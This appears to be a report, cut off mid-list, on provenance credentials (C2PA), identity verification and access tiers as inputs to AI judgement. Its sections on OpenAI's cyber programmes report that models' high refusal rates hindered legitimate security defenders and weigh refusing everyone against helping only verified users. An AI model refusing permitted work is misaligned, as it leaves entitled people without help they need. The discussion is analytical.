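# Provenance Metadata, Verified Identity and Persistent Memory as Inputs to AI Judgement

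## What value judgements depend on and what an AI system is given

People ask AI systems to make judgements such as whether a photograph is genuine or whether a request deserves help. The right answer often depends on facts that can't be determined from the photograph or request alone. A picture of a flooded street may come from this week's flood or from one ten years ago. A request for help breaking into a computer may come from the computer's owner or from a thief. A system that receives only the picture or the text has to guess which is the case.

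Engineers have built three ways to supply some of the missing information. A Content Credential, also called a manifest, is a signed record of statements about a file's provenance (its origin and later history), in a format published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Identity verification, which banks call KYC for "know your customer", checks a person or organisation against documents or other evidence, so that an AI provider can reserve an access tier (a level of service or capability) for users who meet set conditions. Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI system stores and uses in later conversations. The three have little in common technically, but each adds facts about history and relationships to a judgement that would otherwise rest on the item alone. Philosophers were debating how much such facts matter long before chatbots existed.

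### Supervenience and how far its base extends

Philosophers call the way value depends on fact supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) says that one set of properties supervenes on another if and only if no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. Applied to value, this means that two cases cannot differ in value unless they differ in some descriptive fact. The descriptive facts that fix an item's value are called its supervenience base.

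The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched the first in the amount taken, the method, the trust customers had placed in the manager, what he did with the money and everything that followed. Most of these facts lie outside the act in the narrow sense. On a screen, the act is a sum moving from one account to another, and an honest transfer might look exactly the same.

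So the base has to be broad, at least for this case, and not every supervenience thesis allows for that. G. E. Moore wrote in 1922 that two things cannot differ in quality without differing in intrinsic nature, which ties quality to what a thing is like in itself. R. M. Hare, who brought the word "supervenience" into print in its modern sense in 1952, tied moral properties to natural ones, and an act's natural properties can include where it came from and whom it affects. An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosophers Paull and Sider illustrates the difference between a narrow base and a broad one. In the example, a thing has property M if and only if it is P and something else in its world is Q. One world holds an object that is P and another that is Q, while a second world holds only an object that is P. The two P-objects are alike in every property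 on the list {P, Q}, but only the first has M. Jaegwon Kim's diagnosis was that this kind of problem arises when the properties to be explained include relational ones and the base does not.

Like M, being owned, being authorised and being the work of a particular painter are relational facts, about how an item is related to other things or people. Many are also historical, about how the item or situation came about. A description of only the item's own features, however detailed, cannot settle them.

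Philosophers disagree about how large the base must be and what belongs in it. If it contains only natural properties, "natural" needs a definition. If it contains every property, the principle becomes trivial, because a difference in value is then itself a difference in the base. Frank Jackson proposed the set of properties that descriptive words pick out, but critics reply that a language like ours may lack words for some of the differences that matter. Philosophers also disagree about whether even a complete description would settle every question of value. For this report, the term "descriptive facts", including historical and relational ones, is precise enough.

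Supervenience is a claim about what varies with what, and it doesn't explain why. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers now widely agree that it does not fully capture the kind of determination they care about. If two cases look alike but differ in value, supervenience implies that they must also differ in some further fact, but it doesn't help identify that fact or guarantee that anyone recorded it.

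### Three indiscernible pairs

An indiscernible pair is two cases that look the same to an observer but differ in value because of facts the observer does not have. Art theory has used such pairs since at least 1964, when Arthur Danto published "The Artworld". Valentine, a critic of the method, traces it to that essay.

Suppose a forger copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* so well that the copy matches the original down to the position of every molecule of pigment. The two canvases still differ in who painted them and in what they would fetch at auction. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) sets out Nelson Goodman's 1968 answer to the question of whether they also differ as art. Goodman considered a viewer who cannot tell an original from a forgery by looking, but knows from laboratory tests which is which. He held that this knowledge already makes an aesthetic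 difference for the viewer because it changes how they should look, since looking now becomes training for seeing a difference later. He denied arguing that forgeries are worse, and a known forgery can improve a viewer's eye.

Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) gave history a larger role. Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs that share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but differ in how their surfaces rise and fall. We take the flatness of Picasso's canvas for granted and find its patches of colour expressive, whereas members of that society would notice the flatness most. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton supposes that the picture we find violent and disturbing might strike them as cold, restful or dull. Both groups would see the same paint but perceive it in different categories,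 and which category is correct depends partly on the work's history.

Walton's *Aesthetic Properties*, a much later restatement, argues that examining a work, however thoroughly, will not by itself reveal its aesthetic properties, yet someone who perceives the work correctly can perceive them. Walton adds that people usually don't check whether they are perceiving a work correctly. They look, and they are frequently right, much as someone can see a mountain goat on a far ridge without first ruling out mirrors. Similarly, an AI system given only the item itself will often judge well, so long as the item is what such items usually are.

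In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton reports that Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler argued that a forgery doesn't differ aesthetically from its original, because discovering the forgery changes none of the qualities one perceives. Koestler called the fact of forgery extraneous information. But Lessing still thought a forged Vermeer lacked originality, judged against the century in which the forger painted it, and no one on their side supposes that a dealer may honestly sell the copy as an El Greco. The original and the copy therefore pose a problem for an AI system that has to decide whether a sale listing is honest, whoever is right about aesthetics.

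Irvin also argues that an undetected forgery harms people's judgement of other works, because they form their idea of the artist partly from it. In the 1930s, for example, Han van Meegeren's forgeries were accepted as genuine and even superior Vermeers. So a false origin in one record can spoil judgements about items whose own records are accurate.

On almost any view, whether someone is entitled to a piece of property depends mostly on its history. In Robert Nozick's theory of justice in holdings, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), it depends entirely on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, his central claim is that a person is entitled to a holding if and only if the possession has the right sort of history. That history begins with a just initial acquisition and may include any number of just transfers and the rectification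 of an earlier unjust taking. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) illustrates the point with two children who trade sweets according to their tastes. If each was entitled to what they had before the trade, Nozick would call the result just. A rule that checked only whether the final piles were equal would miss how they came about, even though a theft could have produced the same piles as the trade.

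Two objections limit how much a judgement should depend on history. In G. A. Cohen's example, a rolling pin accidentally rolls from one kitchen into another, whose owner innocently mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but he surely hasn't become its owner. The Stanford entry argues that Cohen misread Nozick, who required a transfer to confer title and not merely to avoid injustice, but it concedes that Nozick said very little about which transfers do so. A record showing no theft is therefore weaker evidence of ownership than a record showing a sale. The second objection concerns states. Suppose plunderers build an apparatus of coercion, then have a change of heart and use it only to protect people's rights. Our judgement of that state should depend mainly on how it behaves now, however it was founded. Neither objection applies to the ordinary case of two identical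 bicycles, one bought and one stolen, where even someone who rejects Nozick's politics entirely can want to know which was stolen.

Whether an act is wrong can also depend on whether it rectifies an earlier wrong. Taking a bicycle out of someone's shed without permission is theft, unless the bicycle was stolen from you the week before. The earlier theft is a defeater, a fact that overturns the judgement the facts already known would support. Any history that starts too late can leave out such a fact.

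The last pair of cases involves one photograph. A woman sends an intimate picture of herself to her partner, who either keeps it to himself or posts it online. The file may be identical in both cases. Media Defence's *Non-Consensual Sharing of Intimate Images* defines the wrong as sharing a person's sexual images with a wider audience than intended and without the subject's consent. The two cases differ in audience and consent, neither of which is recorded in the pixels. American law has largely come to recognise this distinction. In an interview with Angwin for The Markup, an American news site, the legal scholar Danielle Citron counted 48 states, the District of Columbia and two territories that make it a crime to disclose intimate images without consent, though she added that the law still covers only particular kinds of violation and misses others.

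Tech Policy Press' *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws* describes a case in which the images were not intimate. A man who was stalking Charlotte Hooper, in the United Kingdom, posted her ordinary selfies on pornographic websites, where other men were encouraged to write explicit comments about them. A nudity filter would have allowed every picture, yet it would block an intimate photograph that its subject had chosen to publish. Better image recognition would not help in either case, because the filter would already have identified correctly whether the picture contained nudity.

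The missing fact differs from pair to pair. It is who made the painting, the chain of transfers for the bicycle, and, for the photograph, an understanding between two people that may never have been written down. A record that supplies one of these facts may not include the others.

### The limit on judging from the item alone

The difficulty that the pairs share can be stated formally. Let *x* be everything a system receives about a case, and let a rule be anything that assigns a verdict to each *x*. If two cases have the same *x* but differ in value, any rule gives them the same verdict, which is wrong about at least one of them.

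That argument applies however sophisticated the rule is. A larger model makes better use of *x*, which often contains more clues than people notice, but no amount of training will let it distinguish two cases that are identical in *x*. A random rule may get both cases right by luck, but on average it does no better than the better of the two fixed answers.

Since the cases differ in value, supervenience implies that they also differ in some descriptive fact. A further input *z* that tracks this fact could therefore distinguish them. The tracking can be imperfect, but it must be good enough to change what one ought to do. This requirement is stricter than it sounds, as an invented example shows.

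Suppose an AI system receives 1,000 identically worded requests to test a computer system's security by trying to break in. Of these, 950 come from testers authorised by the system's owner and 50 from people with no authorisation. Helping an unauthorised person does 100 units of harm, and refusing an authorised one does 1. Given only the text, the AI system can either help everyone, which does 50 × 100 = 5,000 units of harm, or refuse everyone, which does 950 × 1 = 950. Refusing everyone does less harm, even though 95% of the people refused are authorised.

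If 80% of the authorised testers hold a credential, and 4% of the unauthorised people have also obtained it, there are 760 authorised holders and 2 unauthorised ones. The AI system helps holders and refuses everyone else.

| Policy | Authorised people refused | Unauthorised people helped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Help only credential holders | 190 | 2 | 390 |

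The credential works because it splits the requests into two groups on opposite sides of a threshold. If *p* is the share of unauthorised people in a group, the average loss per request is 100*p* from helping and 1 − *p* from refusing, so helping is better only when *p* is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Among all 1,000 requests *p* is 5%, but it is about 0.3% (2 of 762) in one group and about 20% (48 of 238) in the other.

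If the dishonest held a credential as often as the honest, *p* would stay at 5% in both groups, and the AI system would still refuse everyone, for a total loss of 950. This is why *z* must track the missing fact. An extra input cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, since a rule can ignore it, and it lowers that loss only when it makes a different response best for some of the cases. An informative input can fail to do this. If 8 of the 50 unauthorised people held the credential, they would still hold it far less often than honest testers do, but helping holders would give a loss of 800 + 190 = 990, which is more than the loss from refusing everyone.

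The total of 390 does not show how many errors the credential policy makes or who bears the harm. The policy makes 192 errors, against 50 for helping everyone, and has the lower total only because the errors it avoids are the more serious ones. If each wrongful refusal were weighted above about 25, helping everyone would have the lower total. Honest testers without the credential bear 190 of the 390. They were refused before as well, so in one sense they have lost nothing, but now their colleagues with the credential are helped and they are not. The owners of the systems that the two dishonest credential holders attack bear the other 200. These owners would have suffered no harm under a policy of refusing everyone.

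### Where the views part

Supporters of wider inputs, critics who worry about privacy, and philosophers who doubt that records can contain the deciding facts could all accept the arithmetic above. They disagree on four questions about which numbers to put into it and what those numbers leave out.

Coverage means whether the records include the fact that decides the case, and for how many of the people or items concerned. The example assumed that the credential showed exactly the right fact, that the owner of that particular system had authorised the holder. A real credential might show a related fact instead, such as the holder's employer. The share of honest people who hold the credential also matters. If only 20% of authorised testers had held it, with the same 2 dishonest holders, helping the holders would have spared 190 honest people a refusal but led to attacks as harmful as 200 refusals,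 so the credential would have been useless.

Reliability concerns whether the records are true and whether people can forge, borrow or remove them. It determines the 4% figure, which may change once a credential becomes valuable, because the people the credential was meant to exclude are among those who want it most.

The question of use is whether an AI system that has the record uses it well. The total of 390 is correct only if the system uses it ideally. Suppose instead that the system mistakenly helps one in ten of the people without a credential. On average, it then helps 4.8 more unauthorised people, which adds 480 to the total, and refuses 19 fewer honest people, which subtracts 19. The total rises to 851, and most of the benefit is lost.

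The records take money, time and privacy from the people they describe. The credential saved a net 560 over 1,000 requests, or 0.56 per request, because honest testers gained 760 and the owners of the attacked systems lost 200. If the burden of proving their identity and leaving a record of it averages more than 0.56 for each person who asks, the credential does more harm than good overall. The 1,000 people in the example include 190 honest testers whom it never helped.

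## The case for signed records of where content came from

A detector looks for signs of fakery in the picture, such as inconsistent shadows or the statistical traces that image generators leave. It works only from the previous section's *x*, which contains fewer of these traces as generators improve. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a trade-press account of how broadcasters use Content Credentials, calls it a losing battle for a newsroom to start checking a clip only after someone has edited or compressed it. The builders of Content Credentials instead want cameras and software to record a picture's history from the moment of capture.

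Signed records need only the cooperation of honest photographers who want to be believed, while a detector has to catch every forger, including those who test their fakes against it before posting them. Credentials help little with pictures that lack them, however, and C2PA (2025) presents its standard as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection.

### From Project Origin to C2PA

Several groups worked on the idea before C2PA existed. News organisations formed Project Origin to prove where digital news came from and that nobody had altered it before it reached the audience. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019, according to Dublin Core. The initiative now promotes the technology and publishes free software for it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, traces today's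 credentials to a prototype that a Microsoft Research team under Eric Horvitz built to certify news reports, videos and transcripts.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021, citing disinformation and online content fraud as their reasons (C2PA 2021). C2PA published a draft standard that September and the first full specification in January 2022. The large AI and platform companies joined later. According to C2PA's announcements, Google joined in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September, and TikTok moved up to the steering committee in July 2026. The founders had wanted to certify real footage, but by then companies had also begun using the credentials to label what their image generators produce.

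IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, lists three uses of signed records for publishers: showing that nobody has changed a file since publication, attaching the publisher's name so that it travels with the file, and attaching details such as the caption, location and usage rights. Bruce MacCormack, who co-founded Project Origin and chairs IPTC's provenance committee, told TV Technology that signed material from trusted parties could take an "express lane" past fact-checkers, whose workload generative tools have increased. A credential may also protect photographers accused of faking a real picture, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026).

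### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of this week's flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software starts by writing assertions. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, gives the example of a photograph whose assertions include details of the camera, a thumbnail of the image and the hashes that tie the manifest to the file. Two assertions are compulsory. The actions assertion records what happened to the file, in this case that the camera created it. C2PA's implementation guidance also requires it to give the type of source, which distinguishes a camera capture from the output of a generative model. The other, called a hard binding, contains a hash.

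A hash function *H* turns a file *f* of any length into a short string *H*(*f*). Changing one pixel changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Anyone who later receives a file *f*′ can compute *H*(*f*′) and compare it with the recorded value *H*(*f*). If they differ, *f*′ is not the file that the camera signed.

The camera then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim. An X.509 certificate, the same format secure websites use, links the public key to the signer. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG.

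At this stage the camera, not the photographer, signs the manifest. IPTC explains that C2PA's current rules allow only hardware and software to sign manifests, while people and organisations identify themselves in a separate assertion.

Certificates expire, so a signature also needs a trusted timestamp. The signing device normally gets one over the internet from a time-stamp authority, an outside service that certifies that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. A picture stamped on Tuesday existed by Tuesday but could be years older. Readers have to rely on the camera's own record to know when it was taken.

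A camera may have no internet connection when it takes a picture, so C2PA allows the timestamp to be added later, as long as the certificate is still in force. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. Camera Bits, which makes Photo Mechanic, a program for press photographers, says in a post quoted by PetaPixel that most cameras that sign pictures lack timestamps.

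The photographer sends the file to a picture editor, who crops it and exports a new version. The crop changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing software creates a second manifest with a new hash, adds the crop to the recorded actions and lists the camera's file as an ingredient. C2PA sorts ingredients by their relationship to the new file:

- A parent is the file from which the new one directly descends, here the original photograph.
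- A component forms part of the result. If the editor placed the photograph beside a map of the flooded area, the map would be a component.
- An input is information that helped to make the result. If someone used a generative tool to extend the sky, the prompt they typed would be an input.

The editing software validates each ingredient as the editor adds it and records the result in the new manifest. A reader's validator can compare only the latest manifest, called the active manifest, with the pixels it has. The reader has to trust the editing software's record of whether the camera's manifest matched the camera's original pixels.

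C2PA recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible, at significant moments such as an export, because each one needs a new signature. That suits Photoshop, which keeps a picture inside the program until the user exports it. Photo Mechanic, which edits captions and other metadata, has no single export step, and Camera Bits' founder, Dennis Walker, says this is why adding credentials to it is hard. The feature was not yet in public testing in February 2026.

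The publisher then adds its name by signing an identity assertion with a second certificate, which validators can check against IPTC's Verified News Publishers List. Few tools can yet redact details that might endanger a source, so IPTC currently advises publishers to remove all earlier manifests at this point and sign the file again. This removes the camera's signed record, leaving readers with only the publisher's assurance about the picture.

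A validator checks that the signature is intact, that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority and that the file's hash matches the one in the manifest. If all three checks succeed, it displays the signer and the assertions. Readers see these only if they use a browser extension, a validation site or a platform that displays credentials. LinkedIn puts a "cr" icon on signed images, and clicking it shows the tool and the owner of the certificate. But LinkedIn removes the manifest from the copy it serves, so readers can't check that copy with another validator.

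### Trust lists and security levels

Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest with it, so an intact signature means little unless you know whose key made it. C2PA keeps a list of the certificate authorities that issue certificates for cameras and software, and a second list for time-stamp authorities. Under the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a conforming product must sign with a certificate that leads back to an authority on the first list, and a conforming validator must check that list.

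A manufacturer qualifies through the conformance programme, which C2PA (2026) dates to late 2025. The programme checks that products follow the specification and meet security requirements, and C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. C2PA turned the known threats into security objectives, then set requirements for meeting them at each of several levels. The requirements cover the content and assertions during creation and transmission, the software's runtime environment, and the signing key. Before issuing a certificate, the authority examines the product's design and current security. It then records the level in the certificate, where a validator can read it.

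Two manifests with identical assertions can deserve different degrees of trust, because one may come from a guarded data centre and the other from a phone whose owner can modify its software. Young and colleagues report that, from version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a device that signs offline can obtain a certificate that reflects its weaker security. They want validation tools to show the difference, but C2PA has not yet decided how.

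### Reconnecting a file to a lost manifest

Social media platforms routinely resize and recompress pictures, and many discard the manifest in the process. Under C2PA, a copy of the manifest can be stored in an online repository, where a validator can find it using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark slightly alters the pixels to encode an identifier. A fingerprint is computed by software from the visible content, and small changes to the picture leave it the same or nearly the same. Fingerprinting requires no change to the picture, but two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the matches.

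Young and colleagues worked out which combinations of these signals justify confidence. They assumed that a picture's maker had generated and signed it in a secure cloud service, and that it had a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, each linked to the others. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might meet after various attacks and errors. Twenty gave high confidence. In each of those, either the manifest is still attached and validates, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

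The exact hash is decisive in both situations. Designers make watermarks to survive editing, so finding one can't show that a picture is unedited. The watermark can recover the provenance of a file that has lost only its manifest. If a platform has also recompressed the picture, the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. This is a serious limit because recompression is so common. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms consider adding their own manifest when they transform a file. They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals, including all fingerprint matches, to forensic investigators.

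High confidence here means that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has altered the assertions since. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of the assertions only when Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing took place online. They think a conventional offline camera can't support high confidence until its maker builds in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware. The strongest guarantee therefore covers AI-generated pictures from large cloud services but not yet most photographs of floods, which are closer to what the newsrooms had in mind.

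The argument comes from a founding member of C2PA and is based on a list of possible cases. It shows which results would justify confidence, but not how often a validator will get them.

### What the builders disclaim

In its 2025 paper, C2PA disclaims any judgement about whether provenance data is "true". A validator checks that the record is well-formed, has not been tampered with and belongs to the file, and that its signer is on a trust list. If a photographer's caption puts a flood in the wrong town, the signature protects that caption just as well as a correct one. TV Technology points out that the signature also can't show that nothing happened to the content before it was first signed.

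C2PA also accepts that records have gaps. Someone may alter a file without updating its manifest, and a later signer may then attach a new one. C2PA holds that people can still trust such a file if they trust the later signer. People already treat reputable newspapers this way, but it means that a credential leaves them to decide whether to trust the signer instead of the picture. The assertions mostly concern how a file was made, and they leave out much that matters morally, such as whether the person in the picture consented to its publication. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more critical and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

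### Adoption and law in late 2026

By July 2026, according to IPTC, Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony had released cameras that can sign pictures, although Leica's and Nikon's used older versions of the standard. Google had added credentials to its Pixel phones. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft were embedding them in AI-generated content, and France Télévisions was signing its daily news broadcast. Google and OpenAI had chosen to combine credentials with SynthID, Google's watermark.

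TikTok reads credentials on upload and uses them to label AI-generated content. The Linux Foundation's *C2PA Welcomes TikTok to Steering Committee, Advancing the Adoption of Content Credentials* (2026) gives a total of over 3 billion labelled items. That total includes items labelled through watermarks and creators' own declarations, so it doesn't show how much the credentials contributed.

The specification keeps changing. Version 2.3, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) dates to 5 January 2026, extended credentials to live video and plain text. By July, IPTC was referring its readers to version 2.4. IPTC knew of no broadcaster using credentials for live video in production.

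C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure does not measure what share of pictures they sign. Young and colleagues expect most files to reach a validator without a credential until use spreads. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a warning, but Young and colleagues worry that people will then dismiss genuine footage that lacks one, such as a bystander's recording of an atrocity.

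A missing camera credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake when few genuine pictures have one. Suppose that no fake has a valid credential. If 10% of genuine pictures have one, its absence multiplies the odds of a fake by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If 90% have one, its absence multiplies the odds by ten, and the honest photographers who took the other 10% come under suspicion.

Lawmakers have concentrated on AI-generated content. Young and colleagues summarised the main duties in January 2026, when California was still amending its act:

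| Starting date | Law | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in all output, offer users a visible one and provide a public detection tool |
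| January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance data that meets established standards, and retain it where feasible |
| January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Platforms that host generative AI systems | Stop knowingly offering systems that omit durable disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users the option of hidden provenance data |

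A company that breaks the EU rule can be fined up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to IPTC, the EU's Code of Practice recommends using both C2PA metadata and a watermark for AI-generated content. The rules also cover text, and Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in August 2026, says they are why Anthropic decided to watermark AI-generated text.

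Young and colleagues support such laws in general but object to two features of California's. The law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, although a skilled attacker can remove even the best watermarks. Older, unsigned metadata formats also count as established standards under the law, so platforms may display information that anyone could have edited. The duty on device makers comes closest to the builders' original aim because it concerns genuine recordings, and it takes effect last.

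### Whether AI models receive credentials

C2PA's specification describes assertions as signals that a validator presents to a user and that "a human" can use to judge how trustworthy a file is. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) calls the labelling both human-readable and machine-actionable, and conventional software already acts on it. TikTok, for example, applies a label whenever the manifest declares AI generation, which requires only a fixed rule. Publishers can also attach an assertion about whether AI developers may train on a work, but this guides data collection and doesn't help a model judge the work.

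None of the uses IPTC lists involves giving an AI model a validated credential as evidence about the picture it is judging. Image models generally work from pixels, so a model would receive the manifest in a file only if separate software extracted it and passed it on. That software would also have to validate the manifest, because a model can't verify a signature by looking at a picture, and anyone can type a claim that a picture has a valid credential.

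## The case for knowing who is asking

Anyone can type "I am authorised to test this system", and a model can't tell from the text whether that's true. Some AI providers therefore verify users' identities and open an access tier to those who qualify, so two accounts can send the same words and get different answers.

### Why providers want to know

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the argument with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a developer who wants to repair a program or from someone who has obtained another company's code and wants to break in.

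A provider could refuse both people, but that can make systems less secure. If a defender can't get help, a flaw may stay open until an attacker finds it another way. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

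OpenAI also expected many models with strong hacking abilities to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited "defender's window" before that happens. On this view, any delay in giving defenders access uses up part of that window.

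The same premise also supports an argument against the access tiers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on OpenAI's lower tier leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. How much a restriction achieves depends on how far the restricted model outperforms anything an attacker can download. If the lead is small, the restriction mostly inconveniences defenders, but OpenAI's tests of its newest models suggest the lead is large, in which case the restriction keeps a dangerous tool from people who could not otherwise get one.

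Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical revenue stream. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the company's claims of public benefit, but the argument from identical requests is sound whoever makes it.

### Trusted Access for Cyber during 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and added automated classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Individuals whose legitimate work triggered these safeguards could verify their identity to reduce the interruptions. Research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

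In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with new tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI was already relying on monitoring as well as identity, and warned that it might limit access for customers whose requests it does not retain because it can see less of what they are doing.

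Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It named the first participating organisations, mostly large banks and technology or security companies such as Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. It also required individual members to use a hardware security key from 1 September or return to ordinary access. OpenAI's help page later gave existing users until 1 October.

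The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra for general use but opened its advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and said that Blue members would get access later. As of 30 November, according to OpenAI's help page, Blue members got fewer refusals from Astra only if they worked in an organisation or workspace that also had Red approval. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, required Red itself.

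OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another specialised model on 5 November. The model went first to selected Red customers, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. At the end of the month, access to the model still required a separate approval. By then the programme also included public bodies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its models.

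In ten months, then, OpenAI let many more people into the programme while asking for more proof at the top of it.

### What applicants show and what each tier opens

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, secure the account with a hardware key and pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a company called Persona carries out the check, which covers a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Passing the check does not guarantee approval.

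Organisations apply by a different route, and OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the workspace they will use. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. In August OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

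The tiers stood as follows at the end of November 2026:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
| Intended work | Secure code review, patching, threat modelling | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, vulnerability research |
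| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards, except in Red-approved workspaces and organisations | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

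The Blue and Red tiers change different protections. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and also runs separate software that screens requests and can block them. When the tiers launched, Blue removed the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's own refusals, while Red supplied a model with different training.

OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, with Red access, completed 95.0%. These results show that a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable gets very little from Blue, the only tier open to individual applicants. They don't measure Blue's overall usefulness, because OpenAI designed the test and chose requests outside most of Blue's intended work.

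An administrator enables Daybreak for chosen staff or projects, the user switches it on for a request, and conventional software applies the tier's safeguards, so the model does not have to weigh the user's credentials. If the user leaves Daybreak off, an approved account gets the same treatment as any other.

### Anthropic's programme and a scheme for biology

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. The contrast had narrowed by the autumn, when OpenAI was also reserving its strongest cyber functions for a short list of organisations. A company may admit thousands of people to one model after an identity check, but only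 a few dozen customers to the next.

OpenAI set up a comparable programme for biology in 2025. OpenAI considers an institution's safety controls and proposed research before relaxing the safeguards. Much of the evidence concerns the laboratory, because verifying a researcher's identity doesn't show how the laboratory stores its pathogens.

### From a real person to an honest purpose

"Verified user" can mean several things. Before a provider could be sure that it should help with a break-in test, it would need to know five facts:

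1. A real person is behind the account.
2. That person is who they claim to be.
3. They hold a certain role, such as security engineer at a bank.
4. The role authorises this act, for example an attack on this server this week.
5. They intend to do what they are authorised to do, and not to use the help for something else.

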